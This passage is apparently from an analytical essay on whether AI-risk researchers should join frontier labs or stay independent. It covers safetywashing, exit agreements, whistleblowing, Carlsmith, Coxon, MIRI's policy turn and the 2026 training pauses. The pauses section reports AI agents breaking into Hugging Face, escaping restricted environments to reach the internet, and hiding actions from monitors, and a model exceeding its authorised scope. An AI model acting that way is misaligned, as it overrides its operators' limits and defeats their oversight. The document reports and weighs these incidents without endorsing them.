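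These correlations compare models with one another, so they show that more capable models do better on many safety tests, whatever made them more capable. They don't establish that safety research speeds up AI. That argument needs evidence that safety work makes models more capable, and RLHF is better evidence for that than anything in the table. Ren and colleagues did show that a company can train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

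Later work complicates this picture. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and finds that capability tests with the same label rank models in similar orders, but safety tests often do not. Some tests labelled refusal, safety detection or bias correlate at about zero or below. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models and found that the three with wide coverage ranked the same 18 models differently. One of the four, R-Judge, tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 real models on the test's headline score. In the same study, models with more academic knowledge completed more customer-service tasks but did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Wang and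 colleagues ran each model only once per test and call their analyses exploratory.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability by much more than general scaling would predict. So some safety work achieves gains that scaling alone would not. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that a more capable model can deserve a worse safety rating because it could help design a weapon and its predecessor couldn't. Researchers who want to do more than improve the product therefore have real options, but they can't identify them just by choosing benchmarks labelled "safety".

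### Safety staff and the company's reputation

Ren and colleagues use the term "safety by association" for cases where people accept research as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. They also think companies report flattering scores to look responsible, especially when regulators or the public are watching. Some pessimists complain that every respected researcher who joins a lab makes this easier.

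OpenAI's superalignment team is the best case for the concern that a safety promise can improve a lab's reputation without the matching work. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 percent of its compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. In spring 2024 several senior members left, citing a lack of support and reportedly because they had not received that share. OpenAI then dissolved the team. 80,000 Hours took this as a sign that OpenAI was investing less in safety than many people had thought.

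80,000 Hours advises people who worry about catastrophe to prefer companies that acknowledge the risk and have teams working on it. This is sensible advice for someone choosing between labs, but it means that a safety team also helps a company hire, including for jobs that have nothing to do with safety.

Staff can push back against the credibility that their employment gives a lab. Members of OpenAI's superalignment team took away some of the company's credibility when they left, which they could do only because they had worked there. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years studying AI risk for a large funder, tried to limit the problem in advance. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), he accepted that taking the job might make people trust Anthropic too much, and he wrote the post partly to explain how far his endorsement went. That works for somebody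 with his readership, but an unknown engineer who privately disagrees with the company still counts towards the size of its safety team.

### Whether labs reward work on the hard problems

In 2022 Soares published two essays arguing that most alignment research focused on the wrong problems. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that directing an AGI toward any goal at all is harder than choosing the goal, and that almost nobody was working on the technical challenges he considered most central. In the second, *On how various plans miss the hard bits*, he assessed then-current research proposals against what he calls the sharp left turn, the point when he and Yudkowsky expect a system's abilities to carry over to new situations without its alignment doing so. He found some proposals promising but thought the field was neglecting this problem.

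If he is right, a method that makes today's models behave well may fail just when it has to work, and improving it adds little to anyone's chance of survival. Christiano would deny the premise, since he doesn't expect a great leap from weak systems to strong ones.

Soares's complaint was about the whole field, so it doesn't show that labs are worse than other places. The case against labs in particular has to rest on a company's incentive to favour research that improves the model it is about to sell. RLHF and the Astra launch are consistent with that. But Ren and colleagues found a similar temptation outside the labs, where researchers can describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

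Ren and colleagues share some of Soares's dissatisfaction but draw nearly the opposite lesson. They call alignment theory, which reasons from large risks down to research problems, a counterproductive guide, and want researchers to measure which problems persist as models grow. This approach works well for sycophancy, which anyone can measure now, but helps much less with the sharp left turn, because a problem that appears only after the turn will not show up in trends from earlier models.

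Soares also attributed much of his pessimism to how few people were attempting the central problems, and denied that it came from alignment being extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. By that reasoning, a lab job that left someone free to attempt those problems could be worth taking, and an applicant would need to ask what the team has published and who chooses its projects.

### What an employee can stop

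In autumn 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, Altman regained control, and he replaced the board. Pessimists can cite this as evidence that formal safeguards fail under pressure. It also shows that employees can have enormous power when they act together, though here they used it to bring Altman back. A researcher worried about AI risk can draw on that power only if most colleagues share the worry.

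80,000 Hours says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, and that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignation will often make no difference and may backfire. It is more hopeful in *What should you do next?*, a more recent page for people already in such jobs. There it urges them to use an influence that "may disappear soon" and gives examples of success, though none of these stopped a launch. It reports that OpenAI employees who objected to the company's political activities won clarifications and commitments. Its other examples are people who left. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project.

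Even someone in charge of a lab might not find it simple to decide whether to stop. A reader of Carlsmith's post quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, speaking only for himself, described what he would do if he ran an AI company. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he couldn't tell what it wanted, he would ask what stopping would achieve, including whether governments and other companies would respond or just laugh and carry on. An employee without a veto could then influence the decision only by finding strong enough evidence of what the AI wanted. That offers little comfort to a pessimist who expects a dangerous system to hide such evidence.

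### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith is a useful test case because he shares much of the pessimists' diagnosis. He gives a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future. He thinks that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing the disaster or playing an important part in it, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he can find is either to get lucky or to have less-than-superintelligent AIs solve the problem, and he was more pessimistic after working through it in detail. He writes that a wiser world would not allow any company to do what Anthropic is trying to do.

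He joined to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He thought that his background in philosophy suited him to the task and that the stakes would rise as AI gained influence. He also wanted to see up close what he had been writing about, and to work with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice.

He himself raises the best objection to this job, which is that most of the danger of takeover comes from AIs that disobey their instructions, so improving the instructions may do little. It is far easier to write a rule against taking over the world than to build an AI that follows it. He has some sympathy with this objection but still thinks the work is worth trying. Someone who holds the near-hopelessness view would probably press the objection harder.

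His broader case is that a frontier company can do things others can't. It can study the most advanced models and share the results, show the public alarming model behaviour, set an example to the industry, support regulation, and at the right moment turn its AI to alignment research. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things and guesses that their value outweighs the harm of its contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this comparison must include what its staff would do instead, and he distrusts any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at crippling commercial cost.

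Even if Anthropic did more harm than good, he would not consider that decisive. Employees by default strengthen whatever their employer is doing, but a particular job can have the opposite effect, and he thinks this is true of some safety researchers he knows at companies he trusts less.

He supports what he calls capability restraint, which in its most extreme form is an indefinite worldwide halt. He thinks a halt mostly gives people time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody still has to do that work. He also thinks lab staff can support restraint by sharing evidence of danger. He sees no reason for Anthropic to close on its own, because some of its rivals say they will continue whatever anyone else does. He worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and says he is accepting that drawback. He planned to leave if he decided he had made a mistake or, more likely,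 if he found better work elsewhere. He was also worried about pay and freedom to speak.

Carlsmith's argument is strong against a blanket rule that nobody who fears extinction should work at a lab, but it assumes a higher probability of success than a nearly hopeless researcher would give. "Double-digit" covers everything from 10 to 99 percent, and he says he thinks his plan is much more promising than some prominent critics do. Someone who gave it almost no chance could accept all of his moral reasoning and still turn the job down.

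### The jobs that 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours sums up its advice on working at a frontier lab as "it's complicated". Its guide, last substantially revised in August 2024, draws on three surveys of people the organisation regards as experts. As a rule of thumb, it recommends avoiding work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI while nobody knows how to build it safely. By that standard most jobs at a frontier lab are bad, including research on larger models, but also sales, fundraising, communications, recruitment and operations, which people may wrongly think are neutral. The guide advises against taking these jobs unless the applicant feels "awesome" about the company's leadership as a force for good.

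It makes an exception for technical safety research, some governance work, designing company safety policies, and security jobs that protect models from theft. The reasoning is that a person in these roles can reduce risk even while the company as a whole increases it. Securing a powerful system probably helps no matter who owns it, whereas promoting an irresponsible company does not.

It gives little weight to the excuse that someone else would take the job anyway. A company that makes an offer presumably expects that applicant to do the work better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, the applicant will do more harm. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher whom a lab selects probably adds something the next candidate would not.

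The guide also tells people to keep friends outside the company, to watch for managers moving them towards work they didn't sign up for, and to stay ready to quit. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for jobs that reduce catastrophic risk. A pessimist who joins should therefore decide beforehand what would make them leave.

### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 tested the premise that labs will not stop on their own, and the first supported it. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had been a success for people working inside labs, and 80,000 Hours credits it with influencing OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported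 that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

In June Anthropic supported having a way to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI so that society and alignment research could catch up. MIRI quoted the statement in a newsletter and urged readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt. Anthropic can consistently refuse to stop alone and still want a way for everyone to stop together. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, similarly called for outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to do the same. A promise to admit evaluators is easier to keep than a promise to slow down, because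 it doesn't depend on what rivals do.

The actual pauses followed security failures. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had later paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models, and in August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

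In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents attack its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

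In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in late October.

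Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had advertised a similar problem as solved when it launched GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. The gap in its product line was short, as it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the company claimed the model scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost per task. OpenAI's standard developer rates for the new model are a fifth lower than those for GPT-6 Astra.

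A pessimist can fairly infer from this that labs stop for a particular fault and start again when they judge that they have fixed it. OpenAI spent the eleven days on containing its models, which is a different problem from giving a superintelligence the right aims, and by November it was competing on price and performance again. None of these pauses required a company to stay stopped while a rival took the lead, and Anthropic is less likely to do that under its new policy than under its old one.

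An optimist can fairly infer that labs sometimes stop. OpenAI interrupted the training of its best models and withheld a flagship product because of what its own tests and monitoring, which someone had to build, had found. This is fairly direct evidence that safety work inside a lab can delay a launch, even if no single employee can. It is weaker evidence about how much one more employee would add, and weaker still about whether safety work could delay the launch of a system clever enough to pass the tests while hiding its aims.

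Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so despite commercial pressure. A pause of a few weeks to repair a training environment gives him little reason to be more confident, and the February rewrite is a reason to doubt further that Anthropic would drop out.

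## What independence from the labs gives and what it costs

If a lab employee probably can't stop a launch alone, a worried researcher may do more good by warning people from outside. Researchers who work outside the labs hope to speak freely and to judge the danger without being swayed by their pay or colleagues. They also expect officials and the public to trust them more, and they want to call for a halt to the industry without having to explain why they still work in it.

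Leaving a lab doesn't necessarily make a researcher fully independent. A former employee may be under contract to keep quiet, or may be free to speak but still own shares in the company. Motives other than money can also distort judgement. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman is a billionaire, partly through other investments, but that he earned just $76,001 in 2024 and owns no equity in OpenAI, so the value of his own OpenAI shares can't be what keeps him building AI.

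### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* recounts the news site Vox's finding that the agreement lasted for life and that even admitting it existed would break it. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called the threat "egregious and unusual".

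Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI that April without signing. simeon_c started a forum thread suggesting that funders reward him, and Kokotajlo guessed there that the equity would have been at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He confirmed that this meant giving up about $85 for every $15 the family kept. He wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say, and he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say.

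One reader asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by keeping the money and donating it. Another thought the refusal was clearly worth it, because anyone who had signed a promise not to criticise a major lab should probably not lead an AI safety organisation or work on policy. A reader who had signed several ordinary nondisclosure agreements with OpenAI thought they were reasonable because they cover only particular information, but considered secret non-disparagement agreements much worse. If people don't know that someone has promised not to criticise a company, they may mistake that person's silence for approval. This seems to be the best argument for Kokotajlo's choice, and it holds even if he had nothing damaging to reveal.

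OpenAI reversed its policy within days of the Vox report. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and he had not known about the provision. Vox then questioned whether he had been unaware of it, citing leaked documents from April 2023 with his signature. In a memo described by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed. On those terms, Kokotajlo would keep the shares he had been ready to lose. OpenAI also released former employees from their non-disparagement promises unless the company had made the same promise in return. That exception may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released a majority of former staff rather than all.

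The episode shows that a leading lab used pay to discourage criticism, and Kokotajlo's willingness to lose so much is good evidence that he was sincere. It doesn't show that he was right about the danger, or that the people who signed were hiding similar worries. Since the reversal, it has been a weaker reason to avoid OpenAI, although confidentiality still limits what former employees can say.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

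In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former lab employees asked for wider protection for employees who raise concerns. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities and safeguards that the public doesn't. The companies had only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Employees knew enough to inform the public, they wrote, but their contracts let them raise concerns only with the company. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the group were not yet regulated.

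They asked companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no retaliation through a critic's vested pay;
- a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- a culture in which staff can raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

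The signatures fit the claim that people speak more freely once they have left a lab, though the sample is tiny. Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI, and all four who were still there signed anonymously. Of the seven who had left, five gave their names and two stayed anonymous, which suggests that leaving doesn't remove every fear. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab who signed by name.

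Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found few specific allegations behind the letter. In the *New York Times*' coverage, Kokotajlo made one concrete complaint, which was about Microsoft. He said some staff suspected it of adding an updated GPT-4 to its Bing search engine before testing the model properly, which Microsoft denied. Platformer accepted that confidentiality might explain the lack of detail. That is plausible, but readers can't tell a critic who must keep a scandal secret from one who knows of none. The letter makes a good case for letting employees speak but gives little indication of what they would reveal. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for staff, which partly meets the letter's second principle.

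By August, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once worked on long-term risks had left within several months, Kokotajlo said in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). People who resign in protest are probably more worried than those who stay, so their statements overstate the average concern at a lab. But their departure leaves a less worried group behind, so later statements from inside will understate how worried the original team was. Finding out what lab researchers think therefore requires asking both those who left and those who stayed.

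### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of data. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned in September, writing in a post that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that day that Coxon had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. However, he still held equity in OpenAI.

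Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. But *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger gave his estimate of the extinction risk in a public reply agreeing with Coxon. He was still working at Anthropic, and he added that the company was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. So researchers do not always have to leave a lab to speak frankly, though a junior employee or someone at a less tolerant company may not have the same freedom.

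Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His resignation is therefore not evidence of misconduct. He was well placed to report how fast models were improving and what his colleagues believed, but his work on pretraining gave him no special authority on whether alignment can be solved.

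Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Coxon raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even safety work at Anthropic felt like "being complicit in the race". Before leaving he met Kokotajlo, who told him that quitting was the right decision. People outside the labs can influence one another's judgement too. If Coxon had taken the safety job, the public would probably never have heard about his doubts, even if they had been much the same.

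Resigning did get Jacob Coxon the attention of officials. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. That is a strong claim about a single post, especially since AI agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier, which could also have moved the senators. The evidence of his effect is better in New York, where the City Council speaker asked him to testify while members considered a package of AI safety bills, as The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Lab executives testified too, so officials also listen to companies, but they sought him out as a critic.

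There Coxon said that "some kind of slowdown" at the frontier might be needed, according to News.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026). His original thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, went a little further. He was optimistic about coordination and thought the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on pace. But he feared that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. This is much milder than the halt MIRI wants, and his optimism about coordination sets him apart from the near-hopeless group.

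The same thread discussed why lab staff keep building AI if they believe it could kill everyone, a question people often ask. An employee who calls for a halt has to answer it, but Coxon no longer did. Staff can still call for a halt. Carlsmith supports restraint while working at Anthropic, but he needed a long essay to explain how the two fit together, and a senator or a television audience will rarely listen for that long.

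### Access, influence and pay

Researchers outside the labs give up the information that Hilton and colleagues described, which is a serious loss for anyone trying to understand how the newest systems misbehave. They usually study a model after its release, or earlier on the lab's terms. They can't read internal launch plans, and they rarely have enough compute to repeat a large training run with one thing changed. When GPT-6.1 Astra failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope, OpenAI's own staff found the problem, and most outside researchers learned about it from the news.

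An outsider also has little say in ordinary decisions, such as which tests to run, how long to spend on them and what result should delay a release. A single employee may not have much influence either, but an outsider usually hears about these decisions after the company has made them.

Lab jobs can pay far more than work outside the labs. Anthropic went public in late 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, and many employees will become millionaires as they sell vested shares, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A researcher who refuses a lab job gives up personal comfort and money that could have paid other people to campaign for a halt. Equity can also tie people to a lab after they leave. Fortune's *'I'm just stuck'* (2026) profiles a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 of equity that he considers overvalued.

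### Evaluators who need the labs' permission

Some organisations try to stay independent of the labs while keeping access to their models. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, says it refuses funding from AI labs, though the labs give it substantial free use of their models for testing, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. METR therefore still depends on the labs' cooperation. A company that dislikes one report can offer less access for the next, which gives an evaluator a reason to be tactful.

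So far this has not stopped METR from disclosing the gap in monitoring that it and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. But nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it has fixed such a gap unless the company gives them access.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who under Amodei's proposal would have "employee-like access" to verify safety practices and report incidents. This could remove much of the disadvantage of working outside, and it may be the most useful concession the labs have made to outside scrutiny. How independent the evaluators are will depend on who chooses and pays them, whether a lab can dismiss them, and whether they can publish findings the lab wants to keep private. The four principles in the 2024 letter would be a good minimum, because an evaluator who needs the company's consent before going to a regulator is in much the same position as the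 employees who signed the letter.

### Safety work funded by lab shares

An organisation that refuses a lab's money can still rely on donors who became rich from the lab's shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that Anthropic expects to dedicate about a fifth of its shares to public benefit, including through a programme to match employees' donations. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market debuts of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

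| Holder or donor | Share or gift | Value | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their equity | $112 billion at the debut price | KSL |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic | about $75 billion at the debut valuation (calculated) | KSL |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | about $130 billion at its 2025 restructuring | The New Indian Express |
| Nonprofit vehicle of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | up to 0.8% of Anthropic | possibly over $7 billion at the May 2026 valuation | Protos |

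These sums cover any cause the donors choose, including global health and animal welfare, and no reliable figure exists for how much will reach AI safety organisations. Much of the money also has not arrived yet. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026, but many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

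METR is the clearest example of a possible link. It announced $71 million of new commitments over six months in 2026. Kevin Bass, who writes a newsletter, alleged in a widely read post that Facebook co-founder Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund the Good Ventures Foundation and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which in turn support METR. Protos did not verify the allegations. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Good Ventures' latest tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets without naming Anthropic, but it groups private investments into general categories, so it neither confirms nor refutes Bass's account.

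Moskovitz said that his foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him "no personal benefit". That is a fair reply to a charge of enriching himself, but it doesn't settle the question of influence, because a foundation that holds Anthropic shares can give more when Anthropic does well. The co-founders' pledge shows how large this effect can be. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of about $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would have made the pledge worth about $21 billion. By the debut it was worth more than five times as much. If a halt then halved Anthropic's value, the pledge would lose $56 billion.

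Funding can affect a nonprofit's choices even if the funder gives no orders. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told the news agency AFP that nonprofits tend to reorient their programmes "toward where the money is". She also noted that Anthropic's fund will be a company Anthropic owns, so Anthropic will control the fund's decisions and can choose how much to disclose. Anthropic has said it won't use the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, which appears to rule out paying people to lobby for a halt.

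Lab money pays for some political work on safety. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports a gift to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour safety rules. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million. Anthropic said it wanted flexible regulation that would let people enjoy AI's benefits, but a researcher with almost no hope that AI will go well wants a policy that would end Anthropic's main business. A donor with no lab shares is more valuable to a campaign for such a policy than the amount donated suggests.

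### Incentives to stay alarmed

Critics also make the opposite complaint, that people outside the labs profit from fear. Bass alleges that stories about AI doom raise the value of Anthropic shares, and that this wealth then pays for METR and for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which he accuses of spreading more such stories. This makes little sense for people who want a halt, since their success would probably ruin the shares. It is more plausible for milder warnings that AI is about to become immensely powerful and that Anthropic is the company careful enough to build it. But Bass would need to show that such stories raised the valuation and that the funders intended this, and the donations don't show either.

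An organisation founded to prevent extinction would lose donors, staff and attention if the danger turned out to be small. Its leaders have staked their reputations on a prediction, and most of its employees joined because they already believed it. These pressures can affect honest people, just as equity can at a lab. The financial incentive towards complacency inside a lab is probably much stronger than the one towards alarm outside, because few nonprofits can make their staff millionaires. Social pressure may be equally strong in both places.

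Independence from the labs is therefore a reason to listen to someone, but not to accept their risk estimate. Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve extra weight. For example, Hubinger admitted that his employer had no plan, and Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, which made his own story less dramatic. An outside group earns the same kind of trust when it reports good news. MIRI gave a modest example when it acknowledged that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected.

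### Why independence matters more to a pessimist

Lab access mainly helps with alignment research, while independence mainly helps with persuading people to accept a halt. In the two-world model, suppose access raises what a researcher can achieve in the easy world from 10 units to 20, and independence raises what a campaigner can achieve in the hard world from 1 to 2. For someone who gives the easy world a 5 percent chance, access is worth 0.5 units on average and independence 0.95. At 20 percent, access is worth 2 units and independence 0.8. These numbers are invented, but in general, the less someone expects from alignment research, the less they lose by giving up access to the newest models.

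Even researchers who are optimistic about AI risk need independent evaluators, because a lab's claim that its model is safe is more credible once somebody with no stake in the launch has checked it. Optimists can leave that checking to METR and work at a lab, but a pessimist who wants to ask legislators to close the frontier labs would find it hard to do so as an employee of one.

People listened to Kokotajlo and Coxon, however, partly because they had worked at the labs. Even so, a pessimist would usually be making a mistake by joining a lab just to learn what is happening and then resign publicly. Coxon spent three years helping to make models more capable before he left, confidentiality terms can still bind people after they leave, and very few resignations attract 115 million views. Someone already at a lab who has lost faith in it does have good reason to consider leaving publicly.

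## MIRI's move from alignment research to policy and public outreach

Between 2023 and 2025, MIRI moved most of its effort to policy and public communication. It had worked on the alignment of superintelligence for about twenty years, and describes itself as the first organisation to treat it as a technical problem. MIRI never built frontier models, but its decision was comparable to those of Kokotajlo and Coxon, who each decided alone to leave a lab and speak out. MIRI published its reasons for the change, along with the objections of one staff member.

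### Changes of plan before 2023

MIRI had already abandoned one of its founding beliefs. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build communities of people who cared about existential risk and clear reasoning. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, and on a new research programme with much more engineering from 2017. MIRI recounts this history in its January 2024 strategy update and concludes that it should drop any belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong, however typical of MIRI it may be.

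In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 research push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. This was two people's judgement of their own programme, so it is fairly weak evidence about whether other researchers could succeed with other methods. Soares added that MIRI was regrouping and looking for plans that might still have a chance.

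The search took up much of 2021 and 2022. MIRI continued its research programmes on a smaller scale, debated with other researchers and wrote up its background views. It also helped set up a shared office for other safety organisations such as Redwood Research. MIRI (2025) reports in a fundraising appeal that its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

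MIRI was close to hopeless about alignment more than a year before it turned to policy. It had not turned earlier because an international agreement seemed obviously difficult, and because until 2023 it had much more hope that some advance in alignment would solve the problem, despite how little progress anyone had made.

### The public response in 2023

In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless*. In March *TIME* published his article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by international agreement. The article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). MIRI had not expected people outside the field to react so sensibly. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI scientists, also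 began to warn the public that year. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

In October MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, had become chief executive. That year he took part in one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking everyone for their p(doom). In his written statement, Bourgon said that humanity was "nowhere near solving" alignment. MIRI still hoped that a large research effort would eventually solve it, but he warned that this could take generations.

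In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the majority expected AGI in less than ten years. The median estimate was nine years, and the mean was 14.6, partly because one person answered 52.

### The January 2024 strategy

The strategy that Bourgon published in January 2024 had three objectives. The first was to make major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. The second was communications, largely to support this policy work. The third was to continue research, including some on alignment, though MIRI expected to give it a lower priority. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI's second choice was an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical capacity to stop dangerous AI development if governments later decided to. American tax law limits MIRI's political work as a charity, so it planned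 to cooperate with groups that could campaign more freely.

MIRI said it made the change because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and had gained hope that the public and governments would respond. It lost hope partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. Those models made it more plausible that developers could reach world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. MIRI became more hopeful about a public response because the events of 2023 led it to conclude that the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed, had moved.

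MIRI said that policy seemed "very unlikely to save us", but it thought several other options were worse. It also argued that even if governments rejected a halt at first, policy work could set precedents and prepare for a time when they were more alarmed, for instance after a serious AI disaster that humanity survived. People in the field call such an event a warning shot.

The evidence for the second reason was fairly limited in January 2024. Heavy traffic on a magazine's website shows that people were curious, and a senator can ask for a probability without being ready to vote for legislation. MIRI could reasonably conclude that it had greatly underestimated public interest. But it had almost no evidence about whether that interest would lead to legislation, or whether one country's legislation would lead to an agreement between rivals.

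### The agent foundations team leaves

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy that was blunter than the January document. The objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and MIRI said nothing less would be enough. The next month, *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) listed the projects under consideration, including a new website, a book and an online reference work.

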